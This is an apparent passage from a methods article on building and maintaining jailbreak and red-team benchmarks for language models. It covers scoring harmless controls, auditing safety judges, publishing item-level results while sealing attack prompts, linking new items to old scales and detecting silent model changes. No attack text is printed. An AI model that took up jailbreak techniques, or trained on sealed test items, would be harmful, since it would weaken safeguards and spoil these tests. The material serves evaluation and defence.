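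The set should also include harmless requests that use the same attacks, and the tester should score them separately from the harmful ones. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged two tests of refusal with one that rewards answering harmless requests, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.96 after they reversed the third test's scores so that all three tests rewarded refusal.

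To audit the judge separately for every family and attack category, people could label 100 responses that it called unsafe and 100 that it called safe for each combination. If the judge calls 20% of responses unsafe, and people find that 90% of those and 5% of the rest are unsafe, the corrected rate is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%. The margin of error on the 90% is about six percentage points. Four families and six categories would require 4,800 labels, which may well cost more than running the models.

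Finally, each base request should have a rating for how much harm a full answer could do. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood.

### What to publish and what to seal

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish the result of every item. It presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, with 11 to 252 models per data set. OpenEval stores the original item separately from the input the model received, which for jailbreaks would mean separating the base request from the attacked prompt.

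A record for a red-team set would need at least these fields:

- identifiers for the base request, attack technique, template and item, with the harm and attack categories
- the model's exact version, developer and base model, with the date of the test
- the system prompt, sampling settings and attempt number
- every judge's verdict and any human label.

It is easy to forget to record the base model, and hard to identify it later. In Bulut's leaderboard data, the base model was not disclosed for 34 runs. Bulut also compared the reported scores with the item-level results where both were available and found two broken files. One run had a reported success rate of 69.6%, but every task in its item-level file was marked as failed. An analyst who used that file unchecked would have ranked a strong system last.

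Jailbreak items are hard to publish because the prompts help attackers, the unsafe responses may themselves be harmful, and developers can train on anything public. But a DIF analysis needs the response matrix and the item categories, not the text. The tester can publish the matrix and categories in full, release the text of some items, and give vetted researchers access to the rest.

The sealed items should include techniques and base requests that don't appear in the public items, so that comparing a model's results on the two sets can reveal training on published attacks. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of each sealed item, so that others can later confirm nobody changed it.

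Sealing items protects them less well when the model is closed, because the tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the prompts, an item is no longer secret from that developer after its first use. Adaptive tests expose their best items fastest, because the program keeps choosing the same informative ones.

### Replacing items and checking for drift

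Items lose value as developers train against them and as models improve. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested. A tester should therefore recalibrate the set for each new generation of models, retire items that almost every model now resists, and add sealed or newly written ones.

New items must be linked to the old scale. If new encoding items were 0.5 logits harder to resist than the ones they replaced, and the tester treated them as equivalent, every model family would seem to have become more vulnerable to encoding. To prevent this, the tester can send old and new items to the same models and estimate their difficulties together. The old items used for linking should come from several categories, and the tester should check whether any have shifted for one family since the last calibration.

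A model can change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same questions to one online service two months apart, and the responses differed on 33.6% of items, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. The expected figure has to come from repeated tests with the same judge, because the typical disagreement between two runs across the services they retested was 2.8% with one scoring method and 25% with another.

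The tester would detect such changes by sending a small fixed set of items several times at the start and again at intervals. If a model changes during the study, the tester should record it as a new version and not combine its earlier and later responses. The judge can also change, so the tester should keep every response and rescore all of them whenever it does.
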